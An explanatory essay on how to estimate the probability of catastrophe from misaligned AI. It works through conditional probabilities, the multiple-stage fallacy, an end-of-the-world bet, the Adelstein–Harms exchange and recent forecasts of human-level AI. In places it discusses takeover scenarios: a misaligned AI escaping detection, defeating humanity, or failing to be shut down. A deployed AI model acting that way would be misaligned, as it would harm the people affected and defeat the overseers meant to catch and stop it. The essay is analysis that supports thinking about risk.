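| Early | 60% | 50% | 30% |
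| Late | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Never | 10% | Does not apply | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 36% |

The chance that human-level AI arrives with alignment unsolved is therefore 36%. Since the chance that it arrives at some time is 90%, the chance that alignment is unsolved if it arrives is 36 / 90, or 40%. Multiplying the 90% by 50% would give 45%, which is wrong because the 50% applies only to early arrival. The 36% is not the probability of harm, because people might stop a misaligned system, or it might be too weak to do much damage.

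If 20 percentage points move from early to late arrival, the chances become 40% and 50%. Human-level AI is still 90% likely to arrive at some time, but the total falls from 36% to 30%. Two people can agree on how likely it is to ever arrive but disagree about the danger because they expect different dates.

Later arrival isn't automatically safer. If it followed a badly run pause, and alignment were then 60% likely to be unsolved, the original total would rise to 48%. Gan stresses that extra time helps only if safety research uses it to improve protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. In his scenario, the AI lab has to keep the danger below a limit of close to 1% a month, and it can fall no more than 12 months behind schedule before a rival catches up. It can't stay within both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. His numbers rest on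 the AI Futures Project's judgments and are only as reliable as those are. He also points out that going slowly adds months during which existing dangerous models are in use.

The timing of the extra months also matters. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety until researchers have the system to study, then a burst lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. If he is right, a year's delay just after such a system exists would help safety more than a year's delay now.

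In *When Is “Soon”?*, a reply to Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that the importance of a date depends on what else will have happened by then. If a doctor tells him he will die of cancer "soon", he wants to know whether he will die before someone finds a cure, or before his children are grown. He might not mind the cancer going ten times faster if everything else went a hundred times faster. Likewise, it is not enough to know that machines will far exceed us within centuries. Hanson argues that successive generations have managed their conflicts because neighbouring generations have roughly comparable power, and that they might still manage if a hundred thousand years' worth of change took three hundred. He contrasts this with a machine that grows over a weekend in somebody's basement until it can take over the world. The time between steps 1 and 2 therefore affects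 how plausible steps 5 and 6 are.

Some of the people building AI also think about risk in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what people do. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small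 would take many years. Amodei and Lifland agree that more time helps but differ widely on how much is needed.

### A bet with a deadline

Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had given no time frame, but the bet they made in January 2017 has one. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away, because he could not pay after the end of the world. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

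To see what odds this implies, suppose Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation by lending the money elsewhere. Over 13 years, $100 would have grown to 100 × 1.02^13, or about $129 in 2017 money. If *p* is the probability that misaligned AI ends the world before repayment is due, his expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × $200, which equals $129 when *p* is about 35%. If we ignore everything except money and assume that Yudkowsky would pay, the bet favours Caplan when *p* is below 35% and Yudkowsky when it is above.

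The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 0% the break-even probability is 50%, and at 4% it is about 17%. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, because Caplan could double his money without betting. He therefore described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate the bet was just a loan. The interest rate itself also depends partly on whether people expect extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that people who expect it soon have less reason to save, which makes loans scarcer and pushes rates up.

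Yudkowsky commented under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds, so the 35% should not be read as his forecast. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" to keep the world going.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar deal, in which Greg Colbourn gets $250 now and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Because the wait is under four years, the break-even probability at 2% interest is about 46%. Colbourn is pessimistic, but he had other motives for betting too. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier bet, and in the comments he explained that he mainly wanted to signal how serious he was. The money went to PauseAI, a group he supports. When critics told him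 that he could have borrowed more cheaply, he replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income.

If people are still here in 2030, Caplan will have won, but that won't show that the argument about AI was wrong, because the deadline might have been too early. Someone who gives doom a 5% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100 should still give doom by 2100 about a 79% chance after surviving to 2030. The bet also won't show whether alignment worked or whether nobody had yet built anything powerful enough to test it. Its terms exclude most kinds of serious harm, too. Caplan would win even if misaligned AI killed billions of people but left some alive, or took permanent control of a world full of healthy humans.

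### "Not guaranteed" does not mean "unlikely"

People can also make too much of the gap between "some day" and "guaranteed". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the fallacy in the title, which is to argue that because we have no idea how AI will go, it will be fine.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, expects AI to cause great upheaval. But nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new, and he doubts that anybody can do better with AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that long arguments about doom give people an illusion of predictability, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some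 of it.

Alexander tries three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. One is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either. In response, he asks us to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would feel safe just because no starship had killed us before. We could compare AI to major inventions, which have never wiped out humanity, or to more intelligent successor species, which have usually wiped out their predecessors, and we would need a reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

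Doom doesn't have a 1% chance merely because it is one of a hundred possibilities. The aliens on the ship might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, but listing more harmless possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. A lack of proof also doesn't justify treating a risk as zero. Alexander compares that mistake to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

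The second version seems closest to what Cowen wrote, and it has a clear flaw. "AI does serious lasting harm" covers a great many specific scenarios, and two hundred separate ones with a probability of 0.1% each would make harm 20% likely. Good outcomes add up in the same way, so we can infer very little about the total for either side from the fact that every detailed story is improbable. That fact is a fair criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of one detailed story.

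Alexander's alternative, which is to give a probability of 50% to any statement you are totally uncertain about, also has a problem. Someone could be totally uncertain whether AI will cause extinction, cause disempowerment that people survive, or do neither, and those three can't each have a 50% chance. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which was his own complaint about the list of aliens. His estimate of 33% for human extinction comes from thinking about the question at length, not from this rule.

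Cowen has another argument that doesn't depend on the risk being small, so someone who puts it at 10% could still accept it. He thinks the calm period that most living Americans have known is ending whatever we do, so we can't choose to keep things as they are. Halting AI would mean giving up its benefits, including help with other existential risks, and perhaps letting China take the lead, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation. To assess this argument, we need to compare the chance of disaster if people halt AI with the chance if they go ahead, and weigh the difference against what we would lose by halting.

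According to the interview summary that Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he objects that people worried about AI would reduce freedom and empower the state to guard against a risk that is "far from certain". Risks of 1% and 33% are both far from certain, but a restriction that is far too severe for the smaller risk might be well justified for the larger one.

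## How do doubts about the separate steps combine?

A reader who finds each of the six steps likely, but none of them certain, has to turn six doubts into one. The chain rule of probability does this. For three claims it runs:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. In the cellar example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the river overflows tonight. If it does, the pump has a 50% chance of failing, and if both happen, the cellar has a 90% chance of flooding. The chance of a flood by this route is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%. Using the pump's 1% failure rate on an ordinary night would give 0.18%, which is fifty times too low.

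Products shrink quickly, even when every step looks strong.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.1% |

To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs all six steps, a person must on average be just over 99% sure of each step, given the ones before it. The conclusion also can't be more likely than the least likely step. A sceptic who gives step 4 a 5% chance, supposing steps 1 to 3 hold, must therefore give the conclusion at most a 5% chance and doesn't need to dispute the other steps.

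People often forget to multiply the probabilities of the separate steps in an argument. They find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although adding details can't make a story more probable (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy). So it is natural for a sceptic to count the steps in the argument about AI.

### A long list of premises

In 2012 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, used this reasoning to argue against giving money to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), in a reply to utilitymonster's post. His target was "FOOM", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it soon left people far behind. He listed five premises:

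- P1: fast self-improvement of this kind is logically possible.
- P2: it is physically possible.
- P3: it is economically feasible.
- P4: it is the default result of creating AGI.
- P5: people will develop AGI quickly.

He used antimatter to show why P3 needs to be a separate premise. Physics allows a bomb made from half a gram of antimatter to be as strong as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but producing that much would take two billion years. He defined P(FOOM) as the probability that all five premises are true, and called the case for it "strongly conjunctive". A second list had four premises about whether the institute deserved donations. The last, that supporting the institute makes sense at this time, restates the conclusion.

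Kruel's formula for the probability that all five premises are true is correct even if the premises are not independent. One commenter told him it was wrong for that reason and wrote out the chain rule instead, but the chain rule is just another way to calculate the same probability. It would be a mistake to estimate the five probabilities separately and then multiply them, but Kruel didn't do that, since he gave none of the premises a number.

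Another commenter raised a stronger objection, which was that P3 implies P2, and P2 implies P1. Anything economically feasible is physically possible. Someone who gives each of the three a 70% chance and multiplies will get 34%, but the chance that all three are true is the chance that P3 is true, or 70%. The same commenter thought two premises were unnecessary, because an AI could improve itself explosively without that being the default result, and could do so a thousand years from now. Somebody else added that an AI might leap ahead in ways other than improving itself.

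When a premise is unnecessary, the product is the probability of one route to the outcome:

P(harm) = P(harm by this route) + P(harm by every other route)

The product is then a minimum, and a low minimum doesn't by itself show that the risk is low. Without the repeated and unnecessary lines, Kruel's first list comes down to something like P3. He had substantive arguments about P3, for instance that many discoveries depend on experiments that nobody can speed up much, but numbering his premises made those arguments no stronger or weaker. The steps of the working form also overlap. Step 2 implies step 1, that machines have at least matched people, so a doubt about whether they can should lower the total only once.

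### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, including the Iowa and New Hampshire votes and the gathering of delegates, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied 74%.

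Yudkowsky chose this as his example when he named the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to make an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying moderate probabilities. He blames three errors:

1. People use the wrong probabilities for the later stages. Silver was probably picturing the candidate he had expected to fail, and not one who had just won four rounds. Even people who know the chain rule find it hard to change their minds far enough about a surprise they are only imagining.
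2. They overlook other ways of getting there, so that some of the stages aren't really required.
3. They prefer numbers near the middle. With enough stages, this will drive the probability of anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

The effect of the third error is easy to underestimate. If an event needs twelve steps and each has a 99% chance, the event is 89% likely. Someone who lowers each estimate to 90% because 99% seems overconfident will get 28% for the event.

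Yudkowsky did not think the second error had mattered much in Silver's case. A later wiki article, *multiple stage fallacy*, points out that the error did occur, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention and the sixth stage never took place.

If the first four stages keep their even chances, which multiply to 6.25%, and the market's 74% replaces Silver's 25% for the last two, the total is 4.6%. That is about three times Silver's figure, but it would still have made Trump a long shot, and according to the wiki article, a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. Events with a 2% chance do happen one time in fifty. The evidence against Silver comes from the last two stages, where his 25% looked much too low once people could see who had passed the first four.

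Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance of success for cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman objected in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For example, he thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, since a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He had looked for other routes to revival but found only one that mattered, because he put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had set the probability at which he would sign up before doing the calculation.

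Kaufman admitted that it is hard to adjust for a surprise one has only imagined, and that his first version had included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they came to 75%. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pressed the first point. On Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, the likeliest explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also reduce most of the later dangers. With about thirty probabilities in the list, nobody could adjust each one for everything before it.

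Still, Kaufman thinks the method is usually a good one. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete all the steps that lead to a sale, and it works much better for them than guessing the total. Another commenter remembered top forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, using it all the time. But the comparison with sales is weaker than it looks, because a shop can measure its conditional probabilities, such as the share of people with a filled basket who go on to pay. There are no past cases of misaligned superintelligence from which to measure how often people switch it off in time.

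The name "fallacy" has also caused confusion because, as one of the commenters observed, it can mean either that breaking an event into stages is a mistake or that people make certain mistakes when they do it. Only the second can be true, because the chain rule is a theorem. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning this way. That seems too strong for an argument whose own defenders present it as a chain. A direct guess at the overall probability can also be wrong, and the error is harder to locate.

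The same mistake can exaggerate the risk when someone lists many routes to catastrophe, gives each a modest probability and adds them up. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but that is the chance of catastrophe only if no two of them can happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely condition, it could be barely more than 5%. Reluctance to give very low probabilities also inflates the total. If someone gives fifty mutually exclusive routes 2% each when 0.1% would be right, the total is 100% instead of 5%.

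### When one hidden fact affects several steps

Yudkowsky's first error is the most serious one for the argument about AI, and a small example shows how large it can be. Suppose the world is either "hard" or "easy", with a 50% chance of each. A disaster happens only if three things all go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong in the hard world and a 10% chance in the easy world.

The disaster has a probability of 0.9^3, or 72.9%, in the hard world and 0.1^3, or 0.1%, in the easy one, for an average of 36.5%. Each step has a 50% chance when averaged over the two worlds, and multiplying those three averages gives 12.5%, about a third as much.

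The chain rule gives the same answer if the probability of each later step is conditional on the earlier steps. Once the first thing has gone wrong, the world has a 90% chance of being the hard one, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

| Step | Probability at the outset | Probability given that the earlier steps went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
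| Third | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% (wrong) | 36.5% (right) |

Several steps might depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether people can work out what is going on inside a large neural network. If they can't, they are more likely to train an AI with bad goals, less likely to notice, and less likely to know how to fix it. Someone who considers these three failures separately may well give each a 50% chance and overlook the connection.

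The conditions that make one step more likely can also make another less likely. Suppose the first step is 90% likely in the hard world and 10% likely in the easy one, while the second step is 10% likely in the hard world and 90% likely in the easy one. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the right answer is 9%. This could matter for step 5 of the working form, because an AI whose goals are plainly dangerous may be easier to stop than one whose goals are only slightly off.

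Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide a real example with many stages. They set a high bar, which is AI that can do nearly all valuable work, physical work included, at human cost or less, and that is running at scale by 2043. Each of their probabilities is conditional on the ones above it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent suitable algorithms | 60% |
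| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

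They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they check their estimate for missing routes and for probabilities that aren't really conditional. Conditioning does seem to have changed their numbers. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and would also run a higher risk of war.

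Even so, the cost step and the chip step both depend on how much computing such an AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this could easily be ten thousand times more or less than a human brain's. They expect manufacturing to be easy if the world needs a hundred thousand silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. If the cost step succeeds, the AI probably needs little computing, so the chips should be easier to make. It is hard to tell whether the 46% for the chip step allows for this fully. If the right figure were 85%, the total would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%, so this correction alone wouldn't refute their title.

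Changing other inputs affects the total more. Using 60% for the cost step as well brings it to 2.8%. Step 1 of the working form is about intellectual work, which doesn't require robots, and leaving robots out brings the total to 4.6%. All these inputs date from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so anybody using the method today would need to replace them.

### Five ways to escape

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, applied the method to the danger itself in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that might save us and estimated each one's chance of working if the others have failed. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by Max Harms, gives the following reading of the list, which Harms checked with Adelstein.

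| Way of escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| People catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban the technology | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI requires all five to fail, so its estimated probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Adelstein thinks even this probability makes misaligned AI more likely to kill you than a car accident.

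Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, accuses Adelstein of all three errors Yudkowsky describes. Adelstein knew about the fallacy and had already replied that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He also said that people often make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. He argued that his case differs from Silver's because a candidate who has won three rounds will probably win the rest, while a misaligned AI that nobody has caught might still be too weak to kill everyone.

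Harms's best objection is that Adelstein counts some reasons for hope twice. The third line applies only if ordinary training has failed. Yet Adelstein's reasons for expecting better methods to work include steering an AI's drives by reinforcement learning (rewarding the behavior people want) and training it in many different environments, which are much of what ordinary training already includes. Harms first thought the second line covered only RLHF, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. A commenter corrected him, and Adelstein confirmed that he had meant ordinary methods in general. The correction makes the overlap worse, because a broader second line leaves fewer untried methods for the third.

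The figures below for easy and hard alignment are invented, but they show how this could affect the total. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy and a 30% chance that it is hard. Ordinary training fails 5% of the time if alignment is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard, so it fails about 30% of the time overall, as Adelstein says. Better methods work 85% of the time if alignment is easy and 35% of the time if it is hard, which averages 70%. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 89%, and the chance that better methods will work falls to 41%.

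But anyone who reached 70% by thinking about better methods in general, rather than in a world where the usual ones had failed, could be wrong by this much.

The fifth line has a similar flaw. Adelstein thinks AI might be unable to defeat humanity partly because it would have to run experiments that people would notice. But Harms points out that by that point in the argument, people have already failed to notice or failed to act.

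Harms also disputes Adelstein's 60% estimate that a dangerous AI would be shut down. He splits it into five requirements: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He jokingly quotes Adelstein's remark that five steps at 80% come to about one in three. But Harms has just criticised this method, and it proves no more when he uses it. Five steps at 90% come to 59%, almost exactly Adelstein's figure. Splitting the estimate into steps doesn't settle whether 80% or 90% is closer to the truth, because that depends on how governments and companies would behave.

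Harms objects to Adelstein's moderate numbers because they come from taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by general uncertainty instead of by its details. He imagines applying the same method to years. To survive the next century, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on, and a 99% chance of survival might feel reasonable for a year like 2093 that nobody knows anything about. At 99% a year, the chance that AI kills everyone within a hundred years is 63%. The example shows that relying on general uncertainty at each stage can produce a high estimate of risk as easily as a low one. It doesn't show that Adelstein's particular numbers are wrong, and five stages is not an especially long list.

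The objection about missing routes is partly right. Harms mentions misuse, a single rogue AI among many obedient ones, and gradual disempowerment. Adelstein's 2.6% rightly excludes misuse, which he separately put at 8%, because misuse isn't a case of AI pursuing its own goals. Including it would bring his estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe closer to 11%. The other two routes are harder to exclude, because the five lines treat "the AIs" as one thing that is either safe or not.

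Harms also asked by when the first escape had to happen, and learned that Adelstein meant at any time until the very distant future. The answer doesn't help Harms's side. If the question is about catastrophe by 2100, and there is a 40% chance that nobody has built superintelligent agents by then, the total falls to 1.7%, provided nothing else changes. The book's title begins with "if anyone builds it", so the figure to compare with the book leaves out the first escape, which makes it 2.9%.

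So the objection about double counting changes the number most. We can see how much by changing the third line to 40%, roughly as in the example above, and the fourth to 30%, close to what Harms's five requirements give at 80% each.

| Better methods succeed | People shut it down | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 30% | 9.1% |
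| 85% | 80% | 0.6% |

Two changes that reasonable people might make multiply the risk by three and a half, and two changes in the other direction divide it by four. The risk is proportional to the chance that each escape fails. Lowering the third line from 70% to 40% doubles the risk, because that escape's chance of failing rises from 30% to 60%. Raising the first line from 10% to 20% would cut the risk by only a ninth, because the chance of failing would fall from 90% to 80%.

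Harms prefers to split the argument into two stages, whether people will build superintelligent agents and whether catastrophe will follow if they do. This split is a useful check on the longer list. Adelstein's five numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligent agents. Someone who accepts those numbers but would have said 15% if asked for that chance directly needs to change the direct estimate or at least one of the five numbers.

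A careful forecaster should also allow for the list of steps being wrong. Suppose you are 80% confident in an analysis that puts the risk at 2.6%, and you think the risk would be 30% if the analysis is badly mistaken. Your overall estimate should be 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 8%. The same adjustment lowers a confident pessimist's estimate. If their analysis gives 99%, but they allow a 20% chance that it is mistaken and the risk is really 10%, their overall estimate should be about 81%.

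### From gaps to obstacles

Adelstein listed ways to survive, and Kruel listed things that had to be true for a disaster, but the arithmetic is the same. A commenter under Harms's reply cited the rule of logic behind this, which is that denying that several things are all true means saying that at least one of them is false. If catastrophe needs every step, we survive if any one of them fails. This raises the question of what happens when survival is the outcome that needs every step.

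For each gap on Grace's list, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap turned out to matter. A reader suggested asking of each description whether people there had reached existential security, meaning a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and if not, what stood in their way. The reader thought the resulting list of obstacles might make existential catastrophe from AI look overwhelmingly likely, and personally put the probability at 80%.

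One gap Grace sees in the argument, for example, is that small differences between an AI's values and ours may not be catastrophic. If she is right, powerful AIs with slightly odd goals could run much of the economy without hurting anyone. People would still have to keep those differences small while the AIs helped design their successors, and stop anyone from releasing an AI with much worse goals. Another gap is that AI agents may not be vastly better than people working with ordinary software. If they aren't, people would still need some assurance that the next generation of agents wouldn't be vastly better either.

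If safety requires people to get past eight obstacles, and they have a 90% chance at each, they will get past all of them 43% of the time, which leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe instead requires eight steps, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 43%. Whichever outcome someone divides into stages tends to look improbable, because it happens only if every stage succeeds.

Some of the shift is better justified, because the question has changed. A world that reaches 2100 unharmed but still in danger has avoided catastrophe so far without reaching security. Another reader distrusted long lists of obstacles because a few basic facts, such as how fast AI improves, may settle most of them at once. This is the hidden-fact problem again, and here it raises the estimated chance of survival, since people who have got past five obstacles probably live in a world where the obstacles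 are easy and have a good chance of getting past the sixth.

A reader can use one list to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the other to estimate the chance of avoiding it by then. The two estimates should add up to 100%. If they are 3% and 43%, the remaining 54% is unaccounted for, and the reader should recheck the estimates.

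## Will computers match people and then far exceed them?

Someone can accept step 1 of the argument and doubt step 2. They might expect computers to do every office job by 2040 but to stay at about the level of a very good employee. We can assess step 1 by looking at what AI already does and how fast it is improving, but step 2 depends on whether anything would hold AI near the human level and how the pace of research would change once AI does it.

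### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). A few weeks earlier, Alexander (2026) mentioned in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids.

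AI models also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles every four to four and a half months, which means it grows six to eight times longer each year.

Mathematics and programming are only part of "nearly all intellectual work", though, and they give a machine unusually fast and reliable feedback. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. Nobody can check a business strategy or a plan for a school that way.

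The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that AI models can't learn on the job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thought this whole approach was doomed if the companies were close to a machine that learns as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could do all office work. A reader who uses AI at work every day told him he saw no sign of what Patel was predicting. But Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so he no longer treats models' inability to learn on the job as a reason to expect a long wait.

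Several confident doubts about AI have already proved wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. In a 2022 debate about such failures, the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed that larger models would still have them. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander, who collected these predictions to use against Pinker, replies that GPT-4 could add two and one, and that GPT-5 could solve harder problems.

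People who expected fast AI progress have made mistakes too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

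### When might human-level AI arrive?

In November 2026 the same group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI that capable would satisfy step 1 and part of step 2.

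These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, after grading their scenario, the forecasters thought its events happened too fast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Three months later, a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic far more than the forecasters had expected. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then below 4%.

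Different methods of calculating when a superhuman researcher will arrive gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are close, but the methods are not independent. Several use METR's estimate or AI company staff's reports of their own productivity, so errors in those figures would make several of the dates wrong at once.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, meaning that he thinks it equally likely to come before or after that date. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His forecast is sceptical only by the standards of late 2026; an earlier interview of Erdil by Patel begins under the heading "AGI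 will take another 3 decades".

Paul Christiano, who invented the training method RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, is at the other end. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. The table shows these forecasts and two older ones that Bales and colleagues cite.

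| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Superhuman general-purpose AI | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting site Metaculus | January 2024 | Human-level AI | Expected in 2032 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 33% within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
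| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

The rows describe different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which step 1 doesn't require, so Erdil's date for step 1 alone might be earlier.

Step 1 is still very much in dispute for an argument about harm by 2030, but there is now fairly little disagreement about it for an argument about harm by 2100. To reject the step over the longer period, someone has to expect a lasting ban or a collapse, or name a kind of intellectual work that computers won't be able to do for three generations. People have named many such kinds of work before, and their predictions have a poor record.

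### One quantity or many skills?

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls formal debates a spectator sport but stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies.

One of Pinker's arguments is about step 2. He thinks that people worried about AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

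Alexander answers that his argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will stop at any particular level, including just below human level.

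He also defends the idea that intelligence is something like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and across animal species. AI models seem to show it too. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

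The evidence from AI for a general ability is weaker than it looks, because each generation of models has more computing power and more data. A later edition of an encyclopedia may have better articles on both physics and cookery, but this doesn't show that encyclopedias have a general ability. An AI model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but, on Patel's account, learns poorly on the job also has very uneven skills by human standards.

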